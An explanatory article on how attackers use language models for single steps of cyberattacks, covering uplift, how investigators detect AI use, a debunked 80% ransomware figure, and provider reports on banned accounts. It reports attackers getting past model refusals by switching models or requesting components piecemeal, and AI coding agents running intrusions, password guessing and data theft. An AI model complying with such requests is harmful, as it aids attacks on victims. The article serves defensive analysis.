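# How attackers use AI for single tasks: reconnaissance, vulnerability analysis, phishing and malicious code

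## What does it mean to use AI for one step of an attack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into, spy on, damage or steal from someone else's computer systems. It usually takes several steps. The attacker studies a target, finds a way in, runs code there, explores the system, and only then steals or damages what they were after. Security specialists call this sequence the attack chain. Attackers now use large language models (models, for short) for parts of this work. These are AI systems trained on text that write and analyse language and code on request. A criminal might ask one to correct the Danish in an email, or a spy might ask one to explain an unfamiliar piece of software. This is AI assistance as long as a person chooses the steps and connects them. Attacks in which an AI system carries out long runs of steps by itself are a separate category, though the border between the two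 is blurry.

### An invented intrusion

In a hypothetical example, a criminal gang wants to hold a customer database to ransom. The database belongs to a Danish firm with four hundred employees that makes hospital beds.

The gang starts with reconnaissance. Someone reads the firm's website, job adverts and employees' professional profiles to learn who pays the invoices, who supplies the steel and what software the IT department runs. Someone else probes the firm's internet-facing machines to see which ones respond. Hamin and Scott (2024) point out in *Hacking with AI*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that attackers have long had semi-automated scanners for this probing and that beginners can easily get them. Reading takes most of the time. It requires patience and knowledge of the target's language more than technical skill, and the gang has to repeat it for each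 new victim.

Next the gang needs a way in. The firm's remote-login server may have a vulnerability, a flaw that lets outsiders do what they should not. If the flaw is known and the bed firm has not installed the published fix, the gang can often find or adapt an exploit, which is code that makes use of the flaw. But finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not fixed, can take an expert months, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*.

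The gang can instead deceive an employee by writing to the accounts clerk as the steel supplier and attaching an overdue invoice. This is phishing, and more specifically spear phishing, because the message is tailored to one person. It requires a plausible story and fluent prose. Rodriguez and colleagues list sophisticated deception, finding flaws and writing exploits among the stages whose cost used to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Whether phishing or exploits are the more common way in depends on whose cases are counted. IBM's figures for 2023, cited by Hamin and Scott, put phishing first. In the security company Mandiant's investigations from 2024, according to the trade outlet TechInformed, exploits led with 33% and phishing accounted for 14%.

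When the clerk opens the attachment, malware runs on her laptop and gives the gang control of it. Writing malware that works and that the firm's security software does not flag takes a programmer who knows the operating system and how defenders usually work. Many criminals never learn these skills and instead buy the malware from people who have, sometimes with the servers included.

A clerk's laptop is worth little by itself, so an operator hunts for passwords, gains an administrator's rights and moves from machine to machine towards the database. Because no two networks are alike, this has required an experienced person who can improvise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) how its investigators caught people misusing them. It names the supply of such operators and the supply of working exploits as the two things that historically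 limited attacks. Last, the gang copies out the customer records, slowly or with the traffic disguised so that nobody notices. It then picks out the valuable records, which is long and dull work when there are many, and sends its demand.

The best-known version of the chain comes from the arms maker Lockheed Martin and has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (the malware's link back to its owner) and actions on objectives. Real intrusions involve more, smaller steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test AI systems, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, according to its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

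### What a model can do for the gang

Hamin and Scott sort the possible help into six kinds, all of which apply to the bed firm example. A model can generate text, such as the steel supplier's email in decent Danish. It can also analyse text, for instance by extracting a list of the firm's software from forty job adverts. It can write code, and it can explain other people's code, including where that code might be weak. Some models produce images or voices, which would help if the gang wanted to phone the clerk pretending to be her boss. A model can also answer questions, such as what an error message means or how a certain kind of server works.

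None of this gets anyone into the bed firm's systems. Somebody still has to send the email, run the code, read what comes back, decide what to ask next and notice when an answer is wrong. In June 2023, Hamin and Scott had four people, three of them with no coding experience, try hacking puzzles for learners. One participant lost more than an hour because of one wrong value from ChatGPT. Current models are far more reliable, but with AI assistance the person is still the only link between one step and the next.

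Investigators need shared names for the steps of an attack to say which one an attacker used AI for. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit, bases on observations of real attacks (MITRE, 2026). In ATT&CK, a tactic is a goal, such as initial access, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as sending a malicious attachment. As of October 2026, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Older sources refer to 14 tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" in April 2026 into one tactic for staying hidden and another for disabling defences (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

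MITRE also lists obtaining AI tools as a technique, and describes an attacker's use of a public model as "outsourcing or automating certain tasks". A separate MITRE entry, *Query Public AI Services*, covers asking such a model to gather and digest public information about a target.

The ATT&CK catalogue is better at recording what an attacker did than how much of it the attacker left to a machine. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of misuse of Anthropic's models and found that every action they had observed fitted somewhere in ATT&CK. But the most dangerous users stood out because they had an AI system chain the actions and choose between them, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE's October version adds more techniques that involve AI.

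### Where assistance shades into agents

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that carries out several steps in a row and decides for itself what to do next. In practice, the difference between an agent and AI assistance is a matter of degree.

Suppose the gang's operator is inside the bed firm's network. With a chatbot, he describes what he sees, gets a script back, and copies it over and runs it himself. With a coding tool that can execute commands, he still picks each machine and sets a goal, but the software writes a command, runs it, reads the result and tries again until it reaches the goal. With a system that chains steps, he supplies a list of companies, and several agents scan, break in and copy data in parallel while he is away.

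Anthropic found cases across this whole range between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian espionage group appears at two points on it. A human made each targeting decision when Claude ran commands in victims' networks, but the group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens with nobody involved. It therefore makes more sense to judge autonomy by task than by group. An earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted in 2025, is near the autonomous end of the range because the attackers used the model as an operator instead of an adviser, as Guru and colleagues put it.

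Any account of how far attackers as a whole have moved along the range goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, according to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, said that AI systems could help with several steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without people, and that the experts knew of no fully autonomous attack. By September, Anthropic was describing groups of agents that did the reconnaissance, the break-in and the theft against several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money, so it would be an exaggeration to call even these attacks fully autonomous. More autonomy also does not reliably mean more damage. Several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes came from operations in which a human directed every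 step.

### Uplift, and compared with what

Whether the gang's chatbot matters depends on what the gang could have done without it. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same person could do with the other means available. People use the word loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of its conflicting meanings. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, UK AISI for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, for a new model's gain over an older one. The word also implies that AI helps, when it may make no difference or make things worse. The paper therefore recommends the term "treatment effect", and recommends that any claim specify the AI system, people, outcome and comparison involved.

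The main difficulty in judging how much AI helps an attacker is choosing what to compare it with. A model that points a beginner to the right scanner and explains how to use it looks like a great help if the beginner would otherwise have nothing, less help if they have a search engine, and possibly no help if they have bought ready-made malware. Hamin and Scott had their participants use either ChatGPT or Google Search and other web resources. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, compared people who had AI tools with people who had none. The two designs answer different questions, and neither compares AI with a hired programmer, the alternative that a gang with some money would be considering.

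How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. A model that writes clean Danish does little for an attacker who is already fluent. Hamin and Scott distinguish between AI making skilled attackers better and AI letting people attack who previously could not, and say either may happen. Better attackers should worry a defence ministry with secrets to keep. New attackers are more of a problem for the bed firm, because they mean more gangs.

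Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. As an example of scale, one operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic does not define depth, but judging by its cases, it is roughly how far attackers can get into obscure systems that they do not themselves understand. These are informed judgements more than measurements, because investigators see only the attack carried out with AI and have to estimate what would have happened without it.

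Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish throughput uplift, which is doing a task faster, from capability uplift, which is doing a task that was out of reach. A gang that already writes good phishing emails gains throughput if it can now write five hundred in an afternoon, and gains capability if it can now find a zero-day when none of its members could before. The two can overlap. A job that would have taken a beginner three years was in practice out of reach, so speeding it up counts as both.

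A pair of RAND studies shows how large the second kind of change can be. In the trial, participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, even with eight hours and a leading chatbot from August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding tool that runs commands, using models available by April 2026. It solved each in under an hour. The instructions it was given required no knowledge of security, and the model fees came to less than $20 in total. Beginners who once depended on attack code prepared by more skilled people could now have an AI tool write and run it on demand.

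Both the models and the way they were used changed between the studies, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the jump a better chatbot alone would have brought. The challenges also had no defenders, whereas a real firm may have someone watching for attacks.

### The same request from both sides

The bed firm might hire a penetration tester, a specialist who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find the weaknesses first. The tester would ask a model for much the same help as the gang. Help that serves both legitimate and malicious purposes is called dual use, and it occurs at every step of an attack. Attackers gather lists of a company's employees for reconnaissance, but Hamin and Scott observe that journalists and financial analysts want such lists too. A phishing email may differ from a marketing email only in its purpose. The overlap is nearly complete for vulnerabilities,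 since whoever finds a flaw can then fix or exploit it.

Sometimes the attacker and the defender are the same person. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. The text of a request therefore often gives little indication of whether it is legitimate, and a model's provider has to find out who is asking and whether they have permission. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now routes the riskier dual-use work through a verification programme so that defenders can keep using its models for it.

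## How can anyone tell that an attacker used AI?

If the bed firm discovers the break-in, the investigators it calls in can recover the fake supplier's email, the malware and a record of the gang's movements through the network. They usually can't tell from these whether a model helped, because people write fluent emails and working scripts too. Most of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from other sources, such as the companies that run the models, attackers who left their own files exposed, and criminals' conversations.

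### The AI companies' records

If the attacker used a hosted model, the company that runs it may have the whole conversation as evidence, along with times and account details. Anthropic, for example, drew 13,873 observations of malicious activity from the 832 banned accounts it analysed.

But each company can see only how its own models are used. If a gang plans with Claude and codes with Gemini, each provider has only part of the record, and a gang that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware leaves no record with any company. One account also doesn't necessarily mean one attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who reach premium models through middlemen and register accounts automatically, using up one after another. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says criminals also sell access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Axios'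 *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that some attackers appear to use AI accounts stolen from businesses, in which case the account is in a victim's name.

A company also can't see what happens to its model's answer once the user copies it elsewhere. Google's analysts saw propagandists ask Gemini for help with articles, but never found the results in circulation. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account. A post on the security blog flyingpenguin, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, complains that Anthropic alone detected, attributed and wrote up the 2025 espionage campaign, and that nobody corroborated it. A company has some reason to understate misuse, because it happened on its product, but also some reason to exaggerate it, because it suggests that the product is powerful.

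### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a history of prompts on the user's computer. Anyone who obtains an attacker's history can read what the attacker asked for, whichever company's model answered. The main study of such logs is *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026), from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Biasini told Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. He calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs it contains or how many attackers they came from.

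Talos sorted the activity into three categories: writing malicious software, running criminal operations at a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities.

One of the software builders was a bulk emailer who wanted to know which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked. He knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming, and he often typed only the result he wanted. The model built and ran the whole platform. But the signatures used to verify an email's origin failed throughout the recorded period, and in many sessions the model was repairing its own earlier changes. A French-speaking operator turned published research on a known flaw, React2Shell, into a system for harvesting passwords and access keys. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the operator stole files from 54 of them.

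Some criminals used AI to scale up their crimes. A Russian-speaking fraudster had AI build a chatbot to persuade people to hand over their cryptocurrency. A Spanish-speaking operator used an AI agent to probe small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, and in at least one case the agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

One of the vulnerability hunters seemed to be a legitimate researcher, with written rules on which systems the bug bounty programme allowed them to test and more than 40 well-organised findings. Others were beginners who told the model to find every kind of critical bug and got frustrated when it did not.

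Biasini concludes that how much AI helps attackers depends largely on their existing skill. Unskilled attackers got projects that technically worked but could do little to update or improve them, while skilled attackers got sophisticated results. The cases fit this conclusion, but Talos judged each attacker's skill from the same files that contained the results, so a poor result may have lowered its rating of their skill.

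A second set of logs covers more than 1,000 AI sessions. An attacker left them on a server he had broken into, and the server's operator found them and passed them on, according to it-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*. The research group OALABS published its analysis of them in June 2026. The attacker seems to have been a young man in Addis Ababa with little skill. He carelessly had Claude edit his CV, which included his full name, yet he breached at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* adds that nothing in the logs confirmed that he made any money from this. He is therefore a counterexample to Biasini's claim if success means breaching companies, but not clearly one if it means making money.

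Biasini also found that guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop models from helping with harm, gave little protection on any of the platforms. Attackers rarely needed technically elaborate methods to get the models to cooperate. The models sometimes refused, but inconsistently. A Portuguese-speaking tester's AI tool refused to make a fake HR form for collecting passwords, but in another conversation it tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website for the same person, without success. When one model refused the Spanish-speaking operator's requests, the operator switched to another that had no such restrictions.

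These attackers all left their files where strangers could find them. More careful attackers are probably missing, so the sample is a poor guide to how common any use of AI is.

The logs can also leave it unclear what AI contributed. One Turkish-speaking attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with up to 582 connected at once. He used AI to fix logins and scheduled jobs across his servers, but no recovered conversation connects it to the mining software. Talos had no conversations from the French-speaking operator, only the standing instructions to the model and the resulting files. The bulk emailer's model wrote a series of campaign messages that he may never have sent. The Portuguese-speaking tester's files contain evidence both that he had permission and that he didn't.

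### Clues in code and prose

Most investigators have no logs and must rely on what they find on the victim's side. Models often write code like a tutorial, with an explanation above every step. When Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals had used AI on a zero-day exploit, it relied partly on comments that read like teaching material and a severity score the model had apparently invented. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, so investigators can use clues in code to find uses of AI that a company's own records miss.

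*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) collects other signs that analysts at the security company Expel look for. Aaron Walton finds scripts with emojis throughout their comments. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry worm in 2017, says he once identified the exact model behind a state-backed group's code, and that emojis were among the biggest clues. Google's analysts examined CANFAIL, malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, and found comments that marked some blocks of code as unused. The attackers had probably asked a model for filler code to disguise the rest.

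Clues like these are good evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw or planned the attack. An attacker can delete comments in seconds, so this method also mainly catches careless people, and code without such clues could have been written by a person or a model. Even if a model wrote the code, the attacker may have copied it from an ordinary programmer who used AI and published the result.

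AI use is even harder to detect in prose. In a report summarised in Muncaster's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (2026), the security company ReliaQuest wrote that "clues" in the incidents it reviewed pointed to several uses of AI, including more fluent deception. Clumsy language used to be a sign of phishing, but fluent language is not a reliable sign of AI, because native speakers and hired translators write fluently too. Attackers can also reply within real conversations. Hutchins recalls in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the Emotet botnet searched victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied in the victims' names. Police shut Emotet down in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

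### Malware that contacts a model

A few malicious programs send requests to a model while they run, and the requests in their code are the clearest technical evidence of AI use. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google examined, contains written instructions for a Gemini model and the model's exact name. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025).

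The existence of such a program does not mean that anyone has attacked with it. PromptLock was a New York university's research project that nobody had used in a real attack, as MalwareTech points out, but news sites and security vendors spent weeks covering it as the first AI-powered ransomware. SiliconANGLE (2025) nevertheless named it in an article about attackers deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. This kind of evidence is also absent in the more ordinary case, where a chatbot writes the malware beforehand. If the bed firm's attackers did this, their finished program would never contact a model.

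### Forums and leaked chats

Criminal forums are useful for learning what attackers buy, sell and hope for, but less useful for learning what works. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes people who claim to build malware with AI, many without proof, and others who doubt that AI will help them much. Anyone selling an AI hacking tool also has a reason to exaggerate. Security companies still use forum discussions as evidence. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* quotes Robert McArdle of Trend Micro, who cited them to support his claim that criminals already have AI write software for them from plain descriptions.

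Leaked private chats are more convincing, since gang members have less to gain from advertising to each other. In leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta, members routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The chats are decent evidence that one group used AI for one task, but they don't show which of the group's attacks began with one of those messages.

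### Surveys and vendors' counts

Investigators find AI use when an attacker makes a mistake or an AI provider is monitoring, so the evidence so far does not show what share of all attacks involve AI.

Asking victims does not help much. The bed firm, for example, has no way of knowing how the gang wrote its email. In a survey of 1,100 security leaders sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, 38% of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that the survey offered no evidence of such attacks. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey said that surveys like this measure perception.

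Vendors' counts of AI attacks depend heavily on which attacks they include. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. As worded, this could include attacks that didn't involve AI, if the attacker used it for something else.

### The 80% paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April 2025, made this mistake. It reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", described the attacks themselves as AI-driven. Two of the paper's four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two were at Safe Security, a company that sells an AI-driven platform for estimating cyber risk.

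The paper's tables show where the number came from. The 2,811 attacks are only the 2024 ransomware attacks by ten groups, the "top 10 AI associated" ones. Two of the ten, Play and Medusa, are missing from the paper's own list of attackers that use AI. Subtracting their 539 attacks leaves exactly 2,272. The paper labelled whole groups as AI users and then counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI was involved.

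There was also little evidence for the labels. The paper's ranking of AI-enabled groups lists eight, and for four of them it cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Those four account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, but Gooding found that none of the advisories mention AI. For Akira, which accounts for another 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page warning that the group was about to start AI-driven attacks in 2025, the year after those attacks.

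Siegel and colleagues treated another vendor's figure just as loosely when they wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release from the email security company SlashNext. Its headline gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch, whether or not AI wrote them.

The 80% figure circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that this "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan itself published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

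In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups himself, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it labelled almost every major group an AI user without evidence, and that Emotet, one of its examples, had not existed for years. Hutchins agreed in a LinkedIn post. As far as he could tell, the paper counted a group as using AI if it used AI for anything at all, and never explained how its authors knew even that. He added that several of the groups had died out before 2023. This last point is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, such as the Maze ransomware, but it does not affect the 80% figure, because all ten groups in that count had recorded attacks in 2024.

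By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline. A note in its place said it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan also gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. Calling for a way to measure AI use is reasonable, but odd in a paper whose subtitle already gives a measurement.

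Gooding also raises a conflict of interest. The paper urged companies to embrace AI in managing cyber risk. Safe Security sells AI for this purpose, and companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper. The count is wrong regardless of this conflict.

### The sceptics and a reply

Beaumont said in October 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. Hutchins claimed more broadly on MalwareTech in September 2026 that most attackers are not adopting generative AI, at least not yet. He argues that they want whatever is cheap and good enough, and that they can already buy malware, phishing or access to a company's network as a service. He thinks vendors exaggerate AI attacks to sell AI defences.

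Hutchins also disputes that AI is why attackers are getting faster. CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, but on CrowdStrike's graph, which begins in 2021, it was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

flyingpenguin likes his practical advice on defence but not his reasoning. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's 29 minutes and rejects its 89%, though both come from the same company's data. That is less inconsistent than it sounds, since timing an intruder is easier than establishing that the intruder used AI. The objection to his dates is stronger. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot went into public preview in June 2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 that November. With a graph that begins in 2021, this leaves hardly any period before AI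 to compare with, although it is hard to see how an early code-completion tool would have sped up many break-ins.

The blog's other complaint is that Hutchins asks readers to trust what he has seen in more than a decade of studying criminals' infrastructure. Readers cannot check this, just as they cannot check CrowdStrike's data. Hutchins also works for a security vendor, Expel. His article leaves out the amateur in Addis Ababa, whose logs provide evidence that does not depend on an AI company's account. One amateur cannot refute a claim about most attackers, but his case is hard to reconcile with Hutchins's remark that every attack involving AI makes headlines, since the break-ins came to light only because he left his logs behind.

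## Which tasks do attackers bring to AI?

AI companies began publishing what attackers ask of their models in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five state-linked groups on the same day. Microsoft's analysts already knew the servers and identities these groups used and shared what they saw with OpenAI, which closed the accounts. The investigation therefore started from known groups and covered what they had asked, including routine requests.

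### The first disclosures

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes mostly mundane requests from five groups. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, researched satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that impersonated universities to get experts to talk, looked for think tanks and drafted text that it probably meant for phishing. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Charcoal Typhoon, from China, asked for scripts, translations and explanations of common security tools. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used the model much like a search engine to look up intelligence agencies and well-known people. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.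 All five groups asked for help with ordinary scripting or coding errors.

Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". It had seen no new attack techniques from this use, and no significant attacks that relied on the models it was monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) also cites earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 gave attackers little beyond what public tools without AI already offered. The comparison with those tools is useful, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

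Google came to a similar view in January 2025 after searching the records of its Gemini assistant for known government-backed groups. It found such groups from more than 20 countries. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) lists coding help, research on published flaws, general technical questions, reconnaissance and advice on what to do inside a network after breaking in among the main uses. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. Chinese groups made requests like those of IT administrators trying to automate routine tasks, and North Korean groups drafted cover letters, probably to place undercover IT workers in Western companies. Russian groups used Gemini little, perhaps only because they preferred other models.

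Google's analysts saw attackers working faster and in greater volume but developing no new capabilities. For skilled attackers, they compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that intruders have used in a great many break-ins, so help of this kind can still matter. Gemini's guardrails also limited what attackers gained. Those who tried to get around them mostly pasted in tricks they had found online, and Gemini refused.

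### New to whom?

OpenAI's view had changed little by October 2025, when Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) announced that month's threat report and wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including propagandists and scammers as well as hackers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes three hacking cases. In one, the operators of Chinese-language accounts, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, had ChatGPT write polite emails from invented academics and adjust the tone and regional vocabulary, then left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also used it to debug their tools. OpenAI judged that they mainly wanted small gains in efficiency. In another case, each account in a Korean-language cluster seemed to have its own narrow job, such as setting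 up a private network server. In the third, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious programs, so he asked for components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

Most of these requests were dual use, which OpenAI calls the "gray zone". OpenAI writes that it found no evidence of novel capabilities, by which it means that the attackers could have got the same help from public sources.

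That statement is about what exists in the world and doesn't cover what a particular attacker could do before. If the gang attacking the Danish bed firm has no programmer and a model writes it a standard password stealer, the gang gains a new capability even though defenders face nothing new. The early disclosures mostly concern state groups that already had programmers, so this difference hardly mattered there, but it matters more for criminals and amateurs.

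In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. Its main evidence was five examples of malware that contacts a model while running, two of which it labelled experimental. The same report described a suspected Chinese group that had consulted Gemini throughout an intrusion, and said this resembled what Google had found in January. By February 2026 Google was again writing of productivity gains, and in May it wrote of "industrial-scale" use. These phrases aren't backed by counts, so they are weak evidence of how fast attackers' habits were changing.

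### What 832 banned accounts did

The most detailed count comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. They are a subset of those banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what the users were doing. For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK then in use.

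Work on malware and on avoiding detection dominates the results:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Obfuscation (disguising code or files) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) | 6.5% |

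The malware category covers 560 accounts, but it includes custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically, so the figure does not mean that 560 people built ransomware. Only 54 users turned to Claude for lateral movement, the job for which the gang in the bed firm example would need an experienced operator. It made up 0.7% of all observations.

This list is very different from the one in 2024, which was mostly reading, translation and small scripts. Attackers may have changed, but the way of finding them had changed too. Microsoft started from known groups, while Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful requests, and a request for malware is much easier to recognise than a question about who runs a firm's accounts department. The 832 accounts therefore probably understate how much attackers use AI for reconnaissance and translation.

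The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that such breadth might once have indicated a mature, well-funded operation. Breadth no longer distinguishes skilled users from less skilled ones very well. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

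Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, found that attackers used a median of 15 techniques, and some used 40 or 50. These figures aren't independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with the first eleven months of the same data, which covered 793 attackers according to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Verizon tested whether the techniques in AI-assisted malware work were new by counting how many known malicious programs already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This supports OpenAI's remark about old playbooks. The test could miss some new methods, though, because the analysts had sorted every observation into a catalogue of known techniques, so a new way of carrying out an old technique would be counted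 as the old one. Verizon also warned that its assessment might already be obsolete, as CGTN (2026) reported in May.

### How Anthropic scores risk

Counting techniques says little about how worrying an attacker is, so Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three components:

- **Threat**, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they seem, what intelligence exists on them and how they try to avoid being caught. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tool use.
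- **Vulnerability**, up to 35 points, has nothing to do with flaws in software here. It covers how capable the model is of enabling the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding tools and direct programmatic access score highest, because they can automate actions.
- **Impact**, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and Anthropic's automated classifiers.

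Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, reasoning that an attack fails if any of them is missing, but Anthropic adds them. Suppose the bed firm's gang has built working malware with Claude but nobody knows of a victim yet. With, say, 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, it scores 50. Multiplication would give zero, and Anthropic would overlook the kind of account it wants to catch early. Guru and colleagues give a second example that multiplication would also score as zero, in which a beginner with no bad intent accidentally makes an exploit that can spread by itself.

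The score measures how concerning a case is. Because it is a sum of points, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not measure uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes treat it as if it did. A user gains points for obvious malice and for hiding from Anthropic, and neither has much to do with how much Claude helped.

Skill and the number of techniques an account used were both weakly related to its risk score. The correlation was 0.28 for skill, after removing skill's own points from the score, and 0.27 for the number of techniques, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude acted as the operator scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Lateral movement was the best single marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for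 all accounts.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months. Anthropic presents this 1.7-fold increase as one of its main findings and takes it as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work.

Almost all ratings of "medium or higher" are medium. Munera notes that fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers in the Verizon data rated high or critical. A third of accounts rated medium or higher at first, and just over half did later. Because the line between low and medium falls near the middle of the group, a modest rise in scores can move many accounts across it.

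Better detection could produce such a rise even if attackers' behaviour didn't change. If Anthropic got better during the year at recognising people working inside victims' networks, it would have banned more of them in the second half. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. Running the later detectors over the earlier conversations would help show how much.

The selection of accounts could also matter. A score that adds up whatever investigators know will tend to be higher for a well-documented account, so better record-keeping could be mistaken for rising danger. However, the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which counts against this explanation because fuller records should have revealed more techniques per account.

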